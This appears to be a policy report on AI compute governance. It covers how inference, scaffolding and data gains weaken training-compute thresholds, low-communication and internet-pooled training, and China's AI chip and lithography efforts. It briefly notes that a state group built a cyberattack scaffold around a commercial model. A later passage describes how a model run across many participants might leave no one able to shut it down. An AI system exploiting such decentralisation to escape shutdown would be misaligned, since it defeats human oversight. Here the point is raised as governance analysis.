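Inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer on each question, either by reasoning through more steps or by making many attempts and combining them. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, that used such a technique to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a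 model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. Ansari offers no measurement for that hundredfold figure, and Goemans and colleagues say that inference can replace training compute only within limits. But he is right that the EU's threshold and the lapsed US one take no account of inference.

A model can gain capabilities from the software built around it, called scaffolding, which can give it tools, a memory or other copies of itself to work with. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and it became the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own elaborate scaffold for cyberattacks around Anthropic's Claude Code. A scaffold costs far less than a training run, and anyone can copy it once its design is known.

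Asset gain comes from resources the developer lacks, such as classified data or a government's expertise in weapons. An earlier study cited by Goemans and colleagues found that specialised data could improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute a thousandfold would. Few actors hold such assets, so the main concern is what governments might do with a model. Asset gain is also the hardest kind of gain to test for before release.

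These gains still depend on the underlying model. Big Sleep and most of the other impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that supervising frontier training remains worthwhile. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but reply that more people can do dangerous things as the models available to everyone improve, even if the best results still need the best model.

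### Why chips stay valuable

Improving a model's performance with more compute at inference weakens training thresholds, but it also gives people a reason to own more chips. A developer who trains a smaller model and runs it longer on each query saves money once, on training, but pays more every time someone uses the model.

Suppose a developer trains with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 and compensates by using an extra 10^17 FLOP on each task. By Barnett's figures, an Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a thousand tasks would occupy one chip for little more than an extra day at full speed. A billion tasks would use an extra 10^26 FLOP, which would cancel the saving and occupy about 3,200 H100s for a year.

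An attacker looking for a few software flaws could avoid the threshold at almost no cost, while a large company or an army that wanted to use the same model everywhere would still need thousands of chips. Export controls can therefore limit large-scale use even after a training threshold has stopped working, but they do little about harms that take only a few successful attempts.

Governments could also ask cloud companies to watch for suspicious inference. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would always take enough computing power to stand out, and checking customers' activity raises legal and privacy problems. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

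### Whether compute caps would slow the algorithms down

If better algorithms undermine thresholds, a government might try to slow algorithmic progress by limiting the compute available for research. Barnett tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the compute and hardware used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper, then counted how many would have stayed under a given cap.

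About half of the algorithmic innovations would still have been possible under severe limits, such as a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 or a cap of eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations used almost no operations, often because they performed the same calculation faster. The Transformer came from experiments totalling about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, run on a machine with less than a tenth of an H100's rated speed. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably won't slow it much in rival states either.

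The paper counts only published experiments that succeeded. Developing an innovation also takes compute for failed experiments and for the larger runs that later prove it works at scale, so a cap might do more damage than the paper's count would imply, but researchers under a cap would also find ways to use less compute. The sample also leaves out post-training and everything closed companies keep secret. Caps may matter more in future, because the compute behind these innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median experiment in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level could slow progress.

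### Three repairs and their costs

Lawmakers could lower the thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects proposals ranging from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Each tenfold reduction keeps a threshold effective for another 2.1 years if training requirements fall threefold a year, or one more year if they fall tenfold. But lower thresholds also cover many more developers, most of them harmless. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold below the frontier as the most cautious option, but one that risks unnecessary burdens. At 10^21 FLOP, requiring anything more than a simple notification would be absurd, since a single H100 running at full speed performs that many operations in less than two weeks.

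A law could instead classify models by their capabilities, as EU law already allows, but somebody has to test the model, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer cannot try every scaffold that outsiders will build later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the main trigger because they cannot account for every risk. They also come late, since a capability can be tested only after at least part of the training is done. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler propose a compromise that uses compute to select models for closer scrutiny and evaluations to determine what their developers must do. This keeps testing affordable, but a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold would not be evaluated.

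The remaining option is to regulate developers rather than individual models. A company that spends heavily on AI would then have duties for everything it builds, including new scaffolds and longer inference. California has taken only a small step toward this. Its revenue test applies on top of the 10^26 threshold, so it exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties but adds no models that the compute test misses. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill proposed in July 2026, has the same limitation. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the bill's higher tiers are based on AI development spending, so they would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, but only if it had begun training a model above 10^26.

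Dropping the compute test would close that gap, but it would also mean regulating companies whose models may pose little danger. Goemans and colleagues add that licensing rules can protect established firms from competition, and that internal safety procedures can turn into paperwork. Rules on developers also do little to control an open-weight model, because the people who modify and run it may have no connection with the company that trained it.

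## Training large models on computers in many places

Frontier training is easier to oversee when each large run takes place in a data centre that officials can find. Decentralised training, in which computers in many places train one model over ordinary or long-distance networks, could change that. Large companies already do this across their own big sites, with little effect on oversight. Small groups that pool hardware over the internet would be much harder to oversee, but their largest well-documented run used about a thousandth as much compute as a frontier run.

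### Why training has usually needed one site

Developers train a frontier model on thousands of chips at once. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their changes to keep the copies identical before starting the next batch. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the online publication Transformer, says the chips update each other several times a second.

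Special cables make these exchanges fast inside a data centre, but over the internet the exchanges would take up nearly all the training time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which each batch takes 4 seconds to process and 60 seconds to synchronise, so the chips work about 6% of the time.

Larger models make the problem worse because they have more weights (parameters) to send. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Training it this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each of its 235,000 updates would take about eight days to exchange.

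### How DiLoCo reduces communication

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, using its own share of the data.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends the difference.
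4. The system averages the differences, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site.

With M sites, the exchange is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

where θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round, θ_m is site m's model at the end of it, and OuterOpt is the rule for updating the shared model. The researchers got much better models from a rule with momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates forward, than from simply averaging the weights.

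If the sites in the earlier example synchronise once every 500 steps, their chips work for 2,000 seconds out of every 2,060, or 97% of the time. The original experiments tested intervals of up to 500 steps between synchronisations, with only a small loss of performance.

Later methods also compress what the sites send. SparseLoCo divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. A site keeps most of what it didn't send and adds it to its next update, so small changes are delayed but seldom lost. Another variant, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues.

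The copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging does not fully correct this, so performance falls as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to experiments that Epoch AI cites. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a centralised run to match its performance, but nobody has tested the method on anywhere near that many sites. Kryś and colleagues say the same experiments suggest that the method works better as models get larger.

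### Large companies joining their own data centres

Large companies spread training over several sites mainly because they struggle to get enough electricity at a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split its Gemini 2.5 training run across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

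The same article sketches a much larger run using 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States. It would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute used for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. The sites would be linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre, which would let them synchronise after every batch instead of relying on DiLoCo. Synchronising would add at most five days to the run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, since separate sites mean more permits, more points of failure and more complicated engineering.

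Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, announced in April 2026, would let a company do this with much slower connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions using 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can usually supply. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. In real training runs, its models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models. A gap this small is still consistent with a loss of compute efficiency like the one described above.

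Decoupled DiLoCo is mainly meant to keep training going when chips fail. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, all the sites had to wait for the slowest. In the new version, a central program merges the updates that arrive within a short window and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could carry on with its remaining chips.

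Google can also add idle or older chips partway through a run. In one test, the researchers quadrupled the number of sites for half of the computation and finished in 62% of the usual time. But the tests were small. In the largest with a reported count of tokens (the word fragments that language models read), they trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. That takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

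Spreading training across many sites does not hide a frontier developer from its government. Even the smallest site in the 10-gigawatt plan would draw 300 megawatts, twelve times as much as the 20,000-chip cluster in the first section. A regulator would have to add up the compute at several sites, but the sites would be large and belong to a company it already knew.

### Groups pooling hardware over the internet

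Kryś and colleagues propose using "decentralised" only for training in which a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates the work. When companies train a model on computers in many places, they call it "distributed". The community projects so far have still had some central coordination.

The best-known early example is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on up to 14 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. Each server trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, and then the servers spent about eight minutes synchronising.

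*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Their servers trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates in only 70 seconds, over connections of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. A scoring system tested whether samples of the participants' updates improved the model, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

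The table compares three models trained over the internet with two trained in conventional clusters. The compute figures use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam where random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
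| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Single cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Single cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than both conventional models on MMLU but worse than both on four of the other six tests. The models used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. It does show that the method can produce a respectable model at this scale, though only by the standards of Llama 2, released in 2023.

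The evidence from INTELLECT-2 is weaker. Prime Intellect tried to improve the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model, through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. This suits slow connections because most contributors only have to generate answers and send them back. More than 800 computers took part. But Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They can't tell whether the cause was decentralisation or reinforcement-learning methods more generally. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

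### How far pooled training is behind

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 or so used for Grok 4. The gap between Covenant-72B and frontier models is probably wider now, since frontier developers have continued to scale up since Grok 4 came out in 2025. Covenant-72B also used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. 0G Labs (2026) disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind, saying that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, but a parameter count alone doesn't show how much compute a run used.

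In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close around mid-2031.

The latest runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, whose report appeared in December 2024. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than the growth in training compute for frontier models. Two runs can't establish a new trend, but they give some reason to doubt that the older one will continue.

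The world has enough hardware for a bigger run. The largest data centres hold less than 2% of all AI computing power, and some of the rest sits idle for long periods. Earlier projects give a rough idea of how much computing power a network could attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. Keeping up that speed for 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, comparable with the training of GPT-4. This estimate is probably too high, since protein simulation is a very different kind of computing from AI training. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, assuming contributors would earn enough to justify buying the equipment. Epoch AI doesn't expect pooled runs to catch up with the frontier this decade.

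Pooled runs could reach a particular capability much sooner, because the compute it requires is also falling. If pooled runs keep growing fivefold a year and the compute required falls threefold a year, a capability that took as much compute as Grok 4 would come within reach after about two and a half years. If the compute required falls sixteenfold a year, it would take a little over a year and a half. These estimates leave out the efficiency lost by adding more sites and, like those in the previous section, assume access to the leaders' methods and data.

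### What governments could lose

Kryś and colleagues expect pooled training to become another way for capabilities to spread, alongside cheaper training and distillation, and to make large runs harder to detect. They also warn that it could make rules based on compute thresholds easier to evade.

Running a model on computers in many places could also leave no one able to shut it down. At present, large-scale use of a model requires a cluster, and a government can approach the cluster's owner. If thousands of participants coordinated directly with one another, there might be no such owner, and the network could keep running after some of them left. No project has yet achieved this. The participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through storage supplied by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose which updates to use.

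Ansari warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade if these methods keep scaling. Distributed training would have to grow faster than frontier training for years to have that effect, and the latest runs don't show this. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists distributed training among the developments that weaken limits on training and would be hard to reverse. He is probably right that it would be hard to reverse, since Google and smaller groups continue to publish their methods.

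Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralising AI would be good overall. They note that it could reduce the concentration of power in a few companies and let people contribute private data to training without handing the data over.

### Reasons for scepticism

Training over the internet saves the cost of a large data centre, but it doesn't reduce the computation that somebody has to pay for. The main start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. That is not much more than GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Large companies can also adopt any better methods the start-ups invent and run them on far more chips.

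Coordination is difficult too, because participants have different machines, and some drop out or send bad updates. Epoch AI thinks engineers can solve these problems. Covenant-72B supports that view for about 20 participants at a time, but it is much weaker evidence for thousands.

Most home computers have too little memory to hold a large model. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to hold a full copy of the model, so the project expected everyone to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are powerful data-centre chips. High-bandwidth memory can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. The start-up Pluralis reduces the memory each computer needs by giving it only part of the model. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of the approach, reports that in June 2026 Pluralis trained a model this way on thousands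 of processors, some of them in gaming machines. But that model had only 8 billion parameters.

Most people who want a capable model can download an open-weight one instead of training their own. The weights of the leading open models are about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so a participant in Covenant-72B could have downloaded one in under five hours. Pooled training would matter more if companies stopped publishing their weights. Volunteers could then train a replacement, but at the scale of Covenant-72B it would be only about as good as a model Meta released in 2023.

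## China's effort to make its own AI chips

Training thresholds and pooled training runs both depend on AI chips, and the United States and its allies control several of the steps in making them. China is trying to develop its own capacity for each step. In 2026 its companies will probably produce about 2 to 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, largely with imported chipmaking machines. Domestic machines could ease its chip shortage in the early 2030s, but China probably won't make the most advanced machines in useful numbers for at least another decade.

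### The steps in making an AI chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern and deposit new material. The finished wafer holds many chips, called dies. A packaging plant then joins processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

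| Step | Leading foreign companies | Main Chinese companies | Foreign controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon | US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE, Yuliangsheng | Dutch ban on EUV; Dutch and US limits on many DUV models |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC | US ban on making advanced AI chips abroad for Chinese firms; US and allied limits on other chipmaking tools |
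| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT | US ban on sales to China |
| Packaging | TSMC | Tongfu, CXMT (plant under construction) | Affected by the limits on HBM and on fabrication abroad |

According to Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (2026), the restrictions began in 2019, when the US put Huawei on a trade blacklist. That same year the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China. In October 2022 the US banned exports of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this ban and the rules that keep Chinese designers from using foreign fabs. The US also banned HBM exports in December 2024. It has since allowed Nvidia to sell China some better chips.

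DUV lithography is the least tightly controlled part of the chain. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Later rules stopped shipments of many advanced models and limited which fabs could buy the others, but some Chinese fabs can still import one capable ASML model.

### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

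An EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which can print very fine patterns. The DUV machines relevant here use 193-nanometre light. The best of them, called immersion machines, put a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more sharply. Even so, they cannot print the most detailed layers of an advanced chip in a single exposure.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gets around this with multiple patterning. Engineers split a dense pattern into several sparser ones and print them in turn, so that the first exposure might draw every fourth line and later ones fill in the rest. In 2023 SMIC used this method to make a "7 nm" processor for a Huawei phone, and it has since come closer to the density of foreign 5 nm chips. (These names now label generations of technology and don't measure anything on the chip.)

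Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* quotes lithography expert Chris Mack's rule of thumb that three immersion exposures cost about the same as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper once a layer needs four. If cost rises in proportion to the number of exposures, four immersion exposures cost about a third more than one EUV exposure.

The larger penalty may come from lost chips. Each exposure has to line up with everything already on the wafer, so extra exposures bring extra chances of error. If each exposure leaves a fraction p of the dies undamaged, then

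yield = p^(number of layers × exposures per layer)

If a hypothetical chip had ten very detailed layers and each exposure ruined 1% of the dies, about 90% of the dies (0.99^10) would work with one EUV exposure per layer. With four DUV exposures per layer, about 67% (0.99^40) would work.

Designers can tolerate more misalignment by leaving extra space around each feature, but that makes the die larger. If the hypothetical die grows from 600 to 720 square millimetres, a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 98 of them instead of 118, ignoring waste at the edges. Combined with the lower yield, that leaves about 66 working chips per wafer instead of 107. Each working chip then costs about 60% more, not counting the cost of the additional exposures.

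Real figures for SMIC's AI chips are scarce. For memory chips, Morgan Stanley estimated in June that CXMT got only about a third as many bits from each wafer as its Western competitors. The bank attributed about a third of that shortfall to CXMT's older manufacturing process.

Skilled engineering can reduce the penalty of using DUV. The American company Micron made competitive memory chips entirely with DUV by designing them around the machines' limits. But memory is easier to adapt than a processor because its structures are highly repetitive, and Micron later adopted EUV anyway. Mack doubts that 3 nm or 2 nm chips would be economically viable without EUV. A government that cares more about having chips than about their price can push DUV further than a commercial firm would, but each working chip still takes more machine time, and China is short of machines.

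### Domestic DUV machines

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started manufacturing lithography machines. Its two unnamed sources would not identify the manufacturer, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a summary by ChinaTechNews. The first buyers were to be the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters reported that the leading producer was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a little-known state company that had brought in teams from several start-ups.

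"Mass production" overstates what the reports describe. The plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). Even 20 machines would be less than half the average number of DUV machines that China imported each year from 2021 to 2024. According to a summary on Slashdot, some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have held back output.

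A new machine also needs long testing in a working fab before a chipmaker can rely on it. SMIC has been testing an immersion machine from another Chinese company, Yuliangsheng, since September 2025. Widespread use of domestic immersion machines is unlikely before 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*.

A month before the July news, Low and colleagues had forecast such machines for the mid-2030s. Their forecast was for machines that could make 7 nm chips in large-scale commercial production, and a handful of deliveries falls well short of that, although ChinaTechNews treated the news as an embarrassment for them. The news is still a reason to expect the milestone somewhat earlier than they did, because Chinese fabs seem willing to buy the machines. Low and colleagues had said that adoption by chipmakers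 would be better evidence of progress than any announcement about a particular machine.

### EUV prototypes and light sources

China also has an EUV prototype. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project in which Huawei was extensively involved had completed it early that year. People familiar with the project said the machine fills most of a factory floor and generates EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. Its builders included former ASML employees and used parts from older ASML machines. James puts the official target for working chips at 2028 and says 2030 is considered more realistic.

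Huawei has confirmed that China is developing EUV machines, but its executive Richard Yu gave no date when he spoke to journalists in autumn 2026, according to the Russian-language article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei is also trying to improve its chips in other ways, such as shortening the connections inside them. It projects that by 2031 it will reach a transistor density comparable to a 1.4 nm process, but this projection does not cover cost or yield.

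In October 2026 Landau Flint, a company founded by a team using research from Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. Staff there estimated that series production was three to five years away, which would mean 2029 to 2031. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) gives the company's figures for its low-power model as more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts and have to run reliably for much longer. An EUV machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages.

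The remaining work can take more than a decade. ASML shipped its first EUV machines to researchers in 2006, but chipmakers began commercial production with its EUV machines only in 2019.

### Memory

China may be able to make more AI processors than it can equip with memory. According to McGuire, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough HBM. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis also expected memory to be the main limit the following year.

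No Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is the closest. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says that CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, is reportedly in risk production, an early run before engineers have fully approved the process. CXMT has reportedly sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and should begin limited production by the end of 2026 and expand it in 2027. Only about 20 to 30% of its HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's previous generation.

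Most of the information about CXMT's HBM project comes from anonymous reports. The company's stock-market prospectus doesn't mention the project, although a packaging plant for HBM is reportedly under construction in Shanghai. Morgan Stanley thinks the process CXMT plans to use for HBM3E is achievable with DUV machines alone, so the lack of EUV machines needn't stop the company.

Huawei says it has designed two types of HBM. In March 2026 it launched an accelerator card with 112 gigabytes of HBM on its Ascend 950PR chip, but it hasn't said who makes the memory. The card shows that Huawei has some supply of HBM, but not how large that supply is or whether a Chinese factory produces it.

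### How much computing power China produces

McGuire estimates how much computing power Nvidia and Huawei produce by multiplying the number of chips each makes by the chips' performance. Huawei makes a million AI chips in 2026 in his median scenario and two million in his high scenario. In the high scenario, Huawei produces about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median scenario, the figure is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. Huawei's production grows in both scenarios, but Nvidia's grows faster and Nvidia's chips improve more.

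Sales figures from 2026 fit the median scenario better. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, according to the market researcher IDC. At that pace it would ship about 1.1 million over the year, or roughly 2% of Nvidia's output by McGuire's measure. DIGITIMES estimates that all Chinese companies together will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, with Huawei making more than half of those sold in China. If the other companies' chips are about as powerful as Huawei's, the national total would be about 4% of Nvidia's output. That assumption probably overstates the power of the other companies' chips, but McGuire's figures for Huawei could also be too low, so 2 to 5% is a reasonable range.

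DIGITIMES also gives Chinese companies a much higher share of the world market, about 13%, but a share based on the number of chips would overstate their computing power. McGuire rates the best American AI chips as about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expects the gap to reach seventeenfold by late 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put the gap at threefold. Estimates for individual chips differ too. McGuire says the Ascend 950PR has less raw processing power than the older 910C, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR's performance between two of Nvidia's previous-generation chips, the H100 and H200.

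Shipments may also overstate domestic production. TSMC made about 3 million AI dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of US rules. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that they have as much computing power as about a million H100s. Some of the chips sold as Chinese since then may contain these Taiwanese dies, and nobody outside Huawei seems to know how many do.

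Even chip production equal to a small share of Nvidia's is enough for a large training run. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, or about 6 × 10^14 operations a second. A million such chips, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, would perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the compute used for Grok 4. Organising that many chips into one run would be very difficult, and the run would leave none for serving customers. But the example suggests that a shortage of chips limits how much China can do at once more than which capabilities it can eventually reach.

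### Whether the controls delayed China or hastened its self-reliance

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls forced his company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. Shipment figures partly support his claim. Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% in a year, to 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

Chinese toolmakers have also gained customers. YMTC, a large memory chipmaker, bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before export restrictions hit it in 2022, and is now moving towards fabs equipped mostly with Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab. SMIC began testing one in 2025.

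China wanted an independent chip industry long before the export controls. Its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, and SMEE was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines. SMEE had trouble selling them because ASML's machines gave fabs better yields and higher output. The controls took away that option, so Chinese toolmakers gained customers that years of industrial policy had failed to attract.

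The argument that the controls worked is based on China's limited chip production. SMIC's most advanced established process is still 7 nm. TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint. IFP, a Washington think tank, credits the controls with helping to maintain an American lead of about five to one in AI supercomputing capacity. McGuire says that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own annual chip production could provide until at least 2028 or 2029.

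Beijing is also partly responsible for Nvidia's falling sales, because Chinese companies need official approval to import even the chips that Washington allows. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, concedes that Chinese chips are slower but argues that their supply is guaranteed. He also admits that Huawei can't make enough to meet demand in China. If Beijing shares his reasoning, relaxing US export controls now would give China more computing power without making it give up its own chip industry.

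Export controls can both delay China's chipmaking and speed up its self-reliance, because the two effects work on different timescales. The evidence for delay is stronger so far, since chips can be counted and their performance measured. The evidence for faster self-reliance is mostly in toolmaking, where results will take years to appear. Nobody can observe how quickly Chinese toolmakers would have improved with unrestricted foreign competition, so the net effect over 15 years remains a matter of judgement. India's Param computers show that a refusal to sell can create a new supplier, but nothing in that case was as hard to copy as an EUV machine.

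### How leverage moves upstream

When China learns to make a product, foreign governments can still restrict what it needs to make that product. Once Huawei had its own AI chips, the machines that print them became more important. If China learns to build the machines, the remaining controls will apply to their components and materials.

Some of these are even more specialised than the machines. A subsidiary of the German company Carl Zeiss makes ASML's EUV optics and supplies no one else, and ASML owns almost a quarter of it. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer) used with DUV machines in China. Chip production on a Chinese-made machine would still be vulnerable to Japanese export controls if it relied on Japanese photoresist.

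But leverage over components acts slowly. Blocking chip sales reduces the buyer's new computing power almost immediately. Blocking sales of chipmaking machines limits how fast the buyer can expand, but the machines already installed keep working. Blocking component sales only affects how many new machines the buyer can build. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, aims to close the remaining route for importing immersion DUV machines, but would leave China with most of the capacity it has already bought.

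Components are also harder to track. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and China's EUV project reportedly bought second-hand parts through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands would have to enforce controls on components together, whereas the United States can restrict Nvidia's sales by itself.

### When the chokepoint might close

The forecasts differ widely, partly because they are for different milestones. A laboratory machine that prints a few chips comes years before a fleet of machines that prints them cheaply and continuously.

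| Source | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at Landau Flint | — | Light source in series production by 2029–2031 |
| Official target, according to James | — | First working chips in 2028; 2030 more realistic |
| UBS, according to TrendForce | High-volume production of machines in 2028–2031 | No machines before about 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | 7 nm production at scale around 2035 | Production at scale from about 2037 to 2040 |

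Huang expects China to have its own advanced lithography by 2030, but he didn't specify DUV or EUV, and he has a commercial interest in persuading Washington that the controls are futile. The Swiss bank UBS, relying partly on Chinese patents, places China roughly where ASML was in 2004. Low and colleagues base their dates on how long ASML took between similar milestones, so the dates are a starting point to adjust rather than a full forecast.

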